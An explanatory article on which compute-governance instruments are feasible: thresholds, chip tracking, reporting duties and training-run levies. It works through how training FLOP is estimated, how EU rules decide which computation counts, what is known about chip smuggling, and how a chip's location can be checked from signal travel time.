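# Which Compute Governance Instruments Are Feasible, Given What Can Be Measured About AI Compute

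## What is AI compute, and which policies are built on it?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or "compute", that AI systems run on. Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Anyone with a copy of the data or algorithms can make another, but compute comes from machines that cost money, use electricity and stand in a particular building, which is why governments have begun to regulate it. Every such rule assumes that someone can measure something about compute. The measurements needed vary considerably from rule to rule, and only some of them exist.

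### Chips, clusters and operations

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, "compute" can mean either hardware or the amount of computation the hardware performs on a task, such as training a model.

The basic hardware is the AI chip, a data-centre processor built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's H100. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed to render images and researchers adopted for AI around 2010 to 2012. A single chip would take far too long to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them through fast networks into a cluster, which works as one system. Some large companies own their clusters, but most developers rent from a compute provider. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated this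 market outside China.

An amount of computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for very large and very small values. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. If FLOP/s is the speed of a car, FLOP is the distance it has driven. The abbreviations look similar and people often mix them up, but the distinction matters here because a regulator can know one quantity without knowing the other.

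Suppose that a cluster has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, and that a job reaches 40% of that peak (its utilisation) for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. The job then takes

$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2.6 \times 10^{6} \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

After a single day, the same cluster would have done about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and if it stood idle, none. Its speed in FLOP/s is the same in all three cases. So the hardware limits how much work a developer can do in a given time, but showing how much was actually done takes separate evidence.

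### Training and inference

A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. For a large language model, most of this computation has traditionally been pre-training on a large body of text. Developers then add shorter phases, such as fine-tuning on examples of a particular task. Inference is the computation a trained model uses to produce outputs, for instance when a chatbot answers a question.

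One inference takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model performs a great many of them. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its AI workload, and one by Google that inference accounted for 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Both figures are old and neither covers the whole industry, but they show that a busy AI cluster is not necessarily training anything.

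Training has attracted most of the regulatory interest because AI progress has closely followed training compute. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, according to Sastry and colleagues. Researchers have also found "scaling laws", regular mathematical relationships in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute, data and model size increase together.

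### Four policy instruments

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU AI Act, for example, sets one at $10^{25}$ FLOP. Regulators use thresholds to decide which models to examine more closely. They presume that models above the threshold are more likely to have dangerous capabilities, and they leave smaller developers alone. With a single threshold, the same duties apply whether a model took two or twenty times the threshold amount.

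Chip tracking means keeping a record of who holds AI chips and where. Sastry and colleagues describe a version in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to an international registry, and auditors would check the entries for chips that were unaccounted for. Each chip might carry a hard-to-copy physical identifier. Other versions rely on inspections or technical checks of a chip's location.

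A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority about a training run, a model or a computing cluster. It can fall on the developer, who knows what the run was for, or on the compute provider, who knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long. Lawmakers often combine it with a threshold, so that only developers above it have to report, but a threshold can also trigger other duties.

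The training-run levy, the least developed of the four, is a charge that rises with the compute a developer uses to train a model. The blogger thezvi, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, proposes a tax that rises more than proportionally with the size of a training run, to discourage the largest runs. Among its options for penalising inefficiency, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) includes a tax on the FLOP each company uses, which would also cover inference. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, evaluate compute taxes as a source of public revenue. According to Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, they distinguish a tax on the stock of compute from a tax on the flow, both of which Albrecht opposes. A training-run levy is a tax on the flow, because a tax on the stock falls on chips and data centres whether or not anyone uses them to train a model.

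It also differs from a token tax. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process and that companies bill for. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines a token tax as a surcharge on inference at the point of sale, which makes it a tax on the use of AI. Most current ideas for taxing AI remain "high-level and undetailed", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. In public debate, people often confuse these different tax bases.

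### Why compute looks governable

The case for all four instruments rests on an argument by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They hold that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few companies control its supply.

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI needs installations that are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, at 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip machine, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Sastry and colleagues concede that someone could build a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and note that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run there, since most data centres also host ordinary computing.

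Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, for example by unplugging the network cable. Nobody can stop others from using a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

The supply chain for AI chips is concentrated enough that a regulator could count chips close to their source. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces. This could change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and warns that this concentration may help regulators for only about as long as engineers need to develop the more ambitious mechanisms.

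The rest of the argument depends on the remaining property, quantifiability. Sastry and colleagues write in their summary that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". They support this by arguing that an inspector can count chips, and that each chip has a known speed, memory capacity and communication bandwidth. In a footnote, they distinguish this from measuring how much compute went into a particular model, and say that methods for doing so are not yet fully standardised. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) makes the argument more briefly, and its example of something easy to measure is also a chip's operations per second. But a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP limits the total number of operations performed, and being able to look up a chip's speed does not make that total easy to measure.

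### Four measurements inside one word

It helps to break "quantifiable" into four separate measurements.

The first is the stock of AI chips, which covers how many exist, of what type, and who holds them. A sale or shipment changes the stock, and a good registry would record that change without anyone looking at what the chips compute.

The flow is the computation the chips perform over some period, in FLOP. Compute providers already hold part of the evidence, because they bill customers by the chip-hour. Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires an assumption about utilisation, which is one source of error in the count.

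Attribution means linking a quantity of computation to the model it served. Suppose a developer rents chips from two providers, and each provider's bills imply about $0.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If both jobs trained the same model, its total of $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is above the EU's threshold, but if they trained two unrelated models, neither model is above it. The flow of computation is the same in both cases. Hardware records alone may not show which case applies, since a chip receives only very low-level instructions, with no label for the project they belong to.

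Completeness means that nothing has been left out. If the same developer also owns a cluster that neither provider knows about, every total so far is too low, even if both providers' records are accurate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats checking a declared amount and checking for undeclared training runs as separate problems. The second is a harder kind of problem because the auditor has no declaration to examine and must search for the runs. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to confirm the figures or rule out other runs. Provider records cover only each company's own business, so they miss chips that developers run on their own premises.

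The instruments draw on these measurements in different combinations:

| Instrument | Stock (who holds which chips) | Flow (how much computation) | Attribution (for which model) | Completeness (nothing left out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Only as a cross-check | Yes, but only above or below a line | Yes | Yes, for models above the line |
| Chip tracking | Yes | No | No | Yes, for chips |
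| Reporting duty | If it covers clusters | If it covers training runs | If it covers training runs or models | Yes, for whatever the duty covers |
| Training-run levy | Only as a cross-check | Yes, as an amount | Yes, at least to separate training from inference | Yes, for every taxable run |

Chip tracking needs the least information, since it doesn't depend on what the chips are doing. The threshold and the levy need the same kinds of measurement, but the levy needs more precision. If an estimate could be off by a third in either direction, a regulator can still be confident that a model estimated at five times the threshold is above it, but a tax bill based on that estimate could be wrong by as much as a third. Every instrument in the table also needs complete coverage. A registry must account for every chip, while a levy must account for every training run, which leaves behind only records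 and a trained model.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

Even if all four measurements were perfect, a regulator would know how much computation each model took but not how dangerous it was. Compute is a measurable proxy for danger, which nobody can measure directly.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute correlates with capabilities and risks, that regulators can learn it early in a model's life, and that outsiders can verify it. They consider it the most suitable metric for a first filter, but advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The reason, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), is that capabilities are already an imperfect guide to risk, and compute is a less direct one because it indicates risk only through capabilities. On that view, no one should use a compute figure to decide whether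 a risky activity may go ahead.

The clearest counterexamples are small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than $10^{23}$ operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure Heim and colleagues give for models like GPT-4. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. A threshold low enough to catch such models would also catch many harmless ones. Large general-purpose models pose a different problem, because they can become more capable with little additional training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which many techniques applied after pre-training improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase.

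Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning during inference and partly because developers now train on data generated by other models. They still consider training compute the best proxy available before a model's release. They recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than to track a fixed level of capability over the years. The low-compute counterexamples are a much weaker objection to this more modest use, because nobody would rely on the filter to find every dangerous model.

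A tax relies more on compute being a good proxy than a filter does, because the developer pays for every unit of compute. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) sets two requirements for a tax base: authorities must be able to verify it from records, data or reports, and it must fit the purpose of the tax. The paper names frontier training compute as a possible base for a tax that funds oversight, where compute only has to indicate which developers create the need for oversight. The base of a tax meant to reduce harm has to track that harm much more closely. If developers responded to a tax on training compute by training less and using more compute for inference, they could have equally capable models and pay less tax.

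## How is the compute of a training run counted, and how accurately?

Developers estimate the total FLOP of a training run rather than measure it directly. They can estimate either how many operations the chips performed during the run or how many operations the model's training required. Erben and colleagues describe both methods, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose between them. Each method is a short multiplication, but it is hard to determine the inputs and to decide which computation counts toward the model.

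### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method is the same multiplication as in the earlier example of a 20,000-chip cluster:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{duration} \times \text{utilisation}$$

A developer knows from its own records how many chips it used and for how long, and the manufacturer's data sheet gives their peak speed. Utilisation, the share of that peak the chips actually reach, is harder to determine. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. According to Erben and colleagues, chips training language models typically reach between 20% and 60% of their peak speed. Someone who knows the number of chips, their peak speed and the training time, but not the utilisation, can therefore only give a range for the compute whose top is three times its bottom. Hardware failures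 matter much less. While Meta was training Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, and this lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%.

The European Commission gives the example of a one-billion-parameter language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. An H100 has a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates that training took about $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The estimate would have been $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ at 20% utilisation and $7.9 \times 10^{23}$ at 60%.

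Peak speed also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 reaches nearly $10^{15}$ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, so confusing the two puts an estimate off by a factor of two, before any error in utilisation. Where a chip handles several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest one, which errs on the side of overcounting. Under EU guidance, all operations count equally, whatever their format. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation will therefore reach a compute threshold in about half the chip time.

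### Counting from the model

The parameter method needs no information about the hardware:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic for a single token. In the forward pass, the model turns its input into a prediction. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this takes about $2N$ FLOP. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It has to calculate how the error depends on each parameter and carry the error back through the layers of the network. Each of these calculations is about as large as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes $4N$ FLOP, which brings the total to $6N$ per token. Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, leaving those parameters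 unchanged while they train the rest. The software can then skip one of the two backward calculations for the frozen parameters, so each of them uses 4 FLOP per token instead of 6.

"Active" matters because some models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only part of their network for each token. Such a model might have a trillion parameters but use only 50 billion for each token. $N$ is then 50 billion, and using the full trillion would overstate the compute twentyfold.

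The amount of training data affects compute as much as the size of the model does. One model in the European Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but took $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but took less compute, $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, because its developer used only 3.3 trillion tokens.

The formula works less well for unusual designs. Image models often apply the same parameters many times to different parts of a picture, so their compute depends on the size of the picture too. BitNet, an experimental kind of language model, replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 could fall to 0.16 for such models, a figure they reach by dividing 6 by 38.3, the factor by which BitNet's arithmetic saves energy. This seems wrong to me as a count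 of operations, 

since an operation that uses less energy is still an operation, and the study itself recommends counting operations equally whatever their precision.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

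The simple estimate leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares the tokens in a text with one another. That computation grows with the length of the text. Most of Llama's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, but around 5% used texts of 131,000. Erben and colleagues include these effects in a detailed calculation and get $4.06 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the simple estimate is only about 6% too low. They also roughly estimate that Llama's fine-tuning on example answers took $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or about 1% of pre-training.

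For the hardware method, the study gives the size of Meta's cluster, 16,384 H100s, but not the chip-hours or the average utilisation. The formula can still be used to calculate how long the run would take at an assumed utilisation. At 40%, the cluster performs about $6.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per second and needs 68 days to reach $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. At 20% it needs 136 days, and at 60% it needs 45. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so the parameter estimate is plausible, though this test is much weaker than a count from Meta's chip-hours would be.

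### How far the two methods disagree

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a database of AI models and their training compute. For 23 of these models, the developers disclosed enough to apply both methods. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work by Epoch AI, which found that the methods differ by at most a factor of two even when analysts have to guess some inputs. Given that average and spread, a factor of two is probably a rough upper limit rather than a guarantee.

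The agreement is also limited evidence of accuracy, because the two methods may not be independent. The study defines utilisation as the number of tokens processed per second, divided by the most that the hardware could process for a model of that design. To calculate this, a developer must first work out how many FLOP each token requires, which is what the parameter method does. If the developer then uses that utilisation figure in the hardware formula, the two methods will agree almost by construction. An independent hardware count needs a different measure of how hard the chips worked, such as readings from counters built into them.

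Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and use their geometric mean to decide whether a model is above a threshold. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is about 18% above the lower one. An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which in this example differs by only about 1%. Averaging can't correct an error that both estimates share, such as a training phase the developer left out of both.

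The European Commission asks for less, letting a developer use any method as long as it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. This is a reasonable demand of a company that knows its own chip-hours and token counts, but it still leaves uncertainty about whether runs near the threshold exceed it. A training run reported at $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could have used up to $1.17 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the EU's threshold.

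### Why the study prefers the hardware method

For regulation, Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method. It is simple and works for any training technique, whether standard or new. It also reveals less about the model than the parameter method, which requires the model's design and the size of its training data. Many developers treat these as trade secrets. A cloud company could also check parts of a hardware estimate. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers can probably use data they already hold to work out how much compute a customer's job used.

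The hardware method makes it hard to tell how much compute each job used when one chip runs several at once. Suppose a group of chips trains a model in 16-bit numbers while also running another model in 8-bit numbers to produce training data. Utilisation figures cover both jobs, and Erben and colleagues note that current tools cannot measure utilisation separately for several processes on one chip. If the law counts only one job, the developer has to run the two on separate chips to measure it, which can slow down training. The hardware method also misses computation on machines that the developer does not control, such as when it pays to use another company's model over the internet.

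For this reason, the study advises regulators not to exempt specific techniques from the count. However, its own rules and the Commission's both contain several exemptions. A hardware total is therefore best used as an upper limit. For example, if a developer's chips could have done only $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the work done on those chips will be below $10^{25}$ under any counting rules.

### Which computation counts?

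The EU AI Act sets its threshold in "cumulative" training compute. According to one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles), this includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

Erben and colleagues turn this into an inclusive rule with two questions. Does the computation directly update the parameters of the final model? Does it create inputs for training that depend on the current state of that model? If the answer to either is yes, it counts. The European Commission uses a broader test, under which developers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions. The two approaches compare as follows:

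| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning | Count | Count, under the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data | Leave out if the data could train other models | Count, including discarded data, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | Leave out | Leave out |
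| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Evaluations and safety testing | Leave out | Leave out |
| Combining existing models | Depends on how the developer combines them | Count the training of the combined parameters |

Reinforcement learning shows why the study's second question is needed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. The study's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP, while training the network on that move took about $10^{11}$. A count of only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Language models have not reached this extreme, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve the model's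 reasoning.

The sharpest disagreement is over synthetic data, which is training data produced by an AI model. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate it if other developers could reuse the data, as they could any other dataset. They point out that an auditor can hardly tell which texts in a dataset are synthetic, or which model wrote them. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute. They acknowledge that their position fits poorly with the recital, which explicitly names synthetic data generation.

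The European Commission follows the recital. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Generating a token requires only forward passes, which take about $2N$ FLOP. If the model that generates the data is as large as the model in training, and the developer keeps one token in ten, each token it keeps takes $20N$ FLOP to generate and $6N$ to train on. The Commission's count for this part of the training is then $26N$ per token, more than four times the study's $6N$. This gap comes from the definition, so it would remain even if the two agreed on every measurement. On a literal reading, the exception for public data would also mean that a developer could lower its count by publishing its synthetic data.

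Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. Neither set of rules counts the original model's training compute toward the imitation's total. If the original took $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train and the imitation took $4 \times 10^{24}$, only the original is above the EU threshold, even if the smaller model can do most of the same things. The study would leave out the original's training compute because nobody knows how to work out what share of it went into the imitation, but it would count the compute used to run the original during distillation.

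Combining models raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains ten models with $10^{25}$ FLOP each and uses them as the starting point for one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, giving $10^{25}$ FLOP, because they expect the combined model to rely mainly on abilities the original models already had. They acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission's wording suggests adding up all ten, giving $10^{26}$ FLOP.

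Both leave out failed experiments, on the grounds that these improve a model only through what people learn from them. The figure can therefore be much lower than the total compute a company used to develop the model.

The study would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, since the measurement error is about that large. This saves paperwork, but small amounts of compute can still have noticeable effects. For example, the research institute AllenAI used preference training to teach its Tülu 405B model which of two answers people would find more useful. This step took about $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, and the model's average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would let regulators who see a particular risk ask for an account of such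 steps.

### Modified models

Developers often keep training a model after they release it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, everything a developer does to a model after its main pre-training run starts counts as work on the same model. The compute count therefore keeps growing, and a later update can take it over the threshold.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the modification would have to use more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and nearly all ordinary fine-tuning uses less. If the company doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for other general-purpose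 models, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

These counting rules are not final. According to the FAQ, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What outsiders can estimate

Researchers outside a company use the same two formulas with worse inputs. For an open model such as Llama 3.1, their estimates can come within a few per cent of a detailed count. For a closed model, they usually don't know the number of parameters or tokens, so they must rely on reports about the hardware.

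Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of roughly $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s. An outsider who knew only this, and assumed a typical duration of two to four months and a typical utilisation of 20% to 60%, would estimate between about $0.8 \times 10^{25}$ and $4.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. This roughly sixfold range includes the EU threshold. Any further detail about the duration or the model's size would narrow it considerably.

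The same problem affects counts of how many models a rule covers. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that in mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above $10^{23}$ FLOP, the level the Commission uses to help identify general-purpose models, and another 126 that were possibly above it. For more than a third of these models, even specialists with a dedicated database could not be sure whether they exceeded that level.

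There appears to be no published training-compute estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. Reinforcement learning has made such estimates harder, because an outsider now needs to know how many attempts a model generated during training as well as how much text it was trained on. In 2025, Erben and colleagues knew of only one developer of reasoning models, DeepSeek, that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. Outsiders can also try to infer compute from a model's benchmark scores, but this method needs constant recalibration because developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute.

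It is often easier to show that a model is above a threshold than to say by how much. In July 2024, xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster that size performs $10^{25}$ FLOP, the EU threshold, in about three days. An outsider with good evidence that a developer trained one model on such a cluster for several weeks can have little doubt that the model is above the threshold, even though their estimate of its total compute could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

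## What can be learned from the chips themselves, and can they be tracked?

Someone who knows how many chips a developer holds can work out the most computation the developer could have done. Governments also have a more immediate reason to track AI chips. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China, and it can enforce those restrictions only if it can find out where chips go after they are sold. This problem prompted much of the recent work on chip tracking.

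The methods range from customs records, which governments already collect, to tamper-resistant meters that would count a chip's operations, which exist only as designs.

### Sales and customs records

Trade records show chips changing hands. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, combines these records with licence applications, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to buyers abroad. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about why smugglers still succeed. Most AI chips sold abroad are designed in the US but made elsewhere, so US officers have few chances to intercept them. A chip may also pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale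 leaves a record, but there may be no one who has them all.

C4ADS, a US non-profit, tried to trace smuggling through such records. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that it examined shipments from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that had travelled through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Some valuable shipments had no entry for weight, freight or insurance. C4ADS counted only chips that a record named explicitly, so its totals are minimums, and probably very low ones. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports. The alleged scheme involved more than twenty times the value of everything C4ADS found on the Southeast Asian route. Customs records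 contain only what the shipper declares, and the paperwork in this case gave Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations.

National totals can still show unusual import patterns. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire says that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia became the world's third-, fourth-, fifth- and eighth-largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. But these countries also have large data centres, so the totals can't show which shipments went on to China. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

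### How many chips are smuggled?

Feldgoise says that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes. The number of chips in these schemes gives a minimum for the total smuggled, and any estimate above that depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. For example, if the known schemes moved 100,000 chips, the true total would be 200,000 with half of all smuggling undetected, and a million with 90% undetected.

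The published estimates of smuggling are correspondingly wide. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites a figure of 140,000 chips for 2024, which would be about 10% of China's capacity for training AI models, or as much as 40% on higher estimates. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI's range for all smuggling up to the end of 2025, as relayed by A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026), is 290,000 to 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", a unit of computing power rather than a count of chips. By McGuire's figures, one of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips counts as about four H100s, so Epoch AI's numbers are not directly comparable with the other two.

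The top of Epoch AI's range is only about five and a half times the bottom, which is precise enough to settle whether large-scale smuggling happens. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. By December 2026 he had acknowledged that some chips had been diverted to China, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026).

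Published AI models may also contain evidence about the chips used to make them. Before training starts, software fills a model's parameters with pseudorandom numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on the type of chip that generated them. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that the researcher Will Depue found that traces of this arrangement can survive training. He identified Blackwell chips from the parameters of six models by four Chinese companies, and his method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. This is good evidence about the type of chip that generated the starting values, but it doesn't show how many chips trained the model or where they were. A Chinese company could have rented Blackwell chips abroad instead of using smuggled ones.

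### Registries

A registry would combine the scattered sales records in one list. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes an entry as an identifier for the chip, the company that bought it and the place where it is installed. Mobile networks already use a similar system. Every phone has a unique number, and networks can block phones whose numbers are on a list of stolen devices.

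AI chips have identifiers too. According to CafeF, Nvidia gives each data-centre chip a digital certificate during manufacturing. There seems to be no general duty to report each transfer, and no government appears to run a complete registry. McGuire argues that the US should at least be able to see any purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere in the world, and that a further rule could achieve this. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

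A registry shows where a chip was supposed to be at the time of the last report. If someone moves the chip without reporting it, the entry becomes wrong. Inspectors can catch this by checking a random sample of chips. If a company has registered 10,000 chips and 2% of them are missing, an inspector who asks to see 150 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip, because $1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 0.95$. This only works if the company cannot prepare for the visit. An inspection also cannot reveal chips that nobody registered.

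### Location from signal travel time

The most promising technical check works out a chip's location from the time a signal takes to reach it and return. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the total time $t$. Since the signal has to cover the distance twice, the chip can be no further away than

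$$d_{\max} = \frac{200{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times t}{2}.$$

The chip is within 1,000 km of the server if the reply takes 10 milliseconds (ms), and within 100 km if it takes 1 ms. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delays. A very cautious regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum instead of in optical fiber, which would raise the distance limit for a 10 ms reply to 1,500 km.

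Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a server there receives a chip's reply after 10 ms. The chip must then be within 1,000 km of the server. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km away, so the chip isn't there, although it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia. If the reply takes 30 ms, the limit is 3,000 km, which includes part of southern China, but a chip in Singapore with a slow connection could give the same result. A fast reply can therefore rule out a restricted country, while a slow one is only a reason to investigate further.

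With servers in several places, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. The servers need to be close to the chips if a permitted location is near a restricted one. Hanoi, for example, is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply arrived within about 1.4 ms. IAPS estimates that such methods are precise to between 10 km and 1,000 km. CSET's figure is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so a small network delay can add more to the reply time than the distance does.

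Satellite positioning such as GPS is far more precise than signal timing, usually to within 3 to 100 metres, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Nearby phone masts or wifi routers can be used to locate a chip to within about 50 to 500 metres, but this typically requires an antenna on the chip. It also requires a map of the transmitters, as Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. IAPS prefers signal timing mainly because the other two methods are easier to falsify. Its lower precision matters less because export controls usually depend only on which country a chip is in.

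Brass and Aarne think that chip makers could add signal timing through software alone, and that a system for checking that chips are outside restricted countries would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Finding a chip anywhere in the world would take a much denser network of servers, and Brass and Aarne list several problems that researchers would have to solve first. They also expect that the most capable adversaries could still interfere with the readings.

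CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, including signal timing. It judged only physical inspections and signal timing to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In simulations of more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about these two methods, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing.

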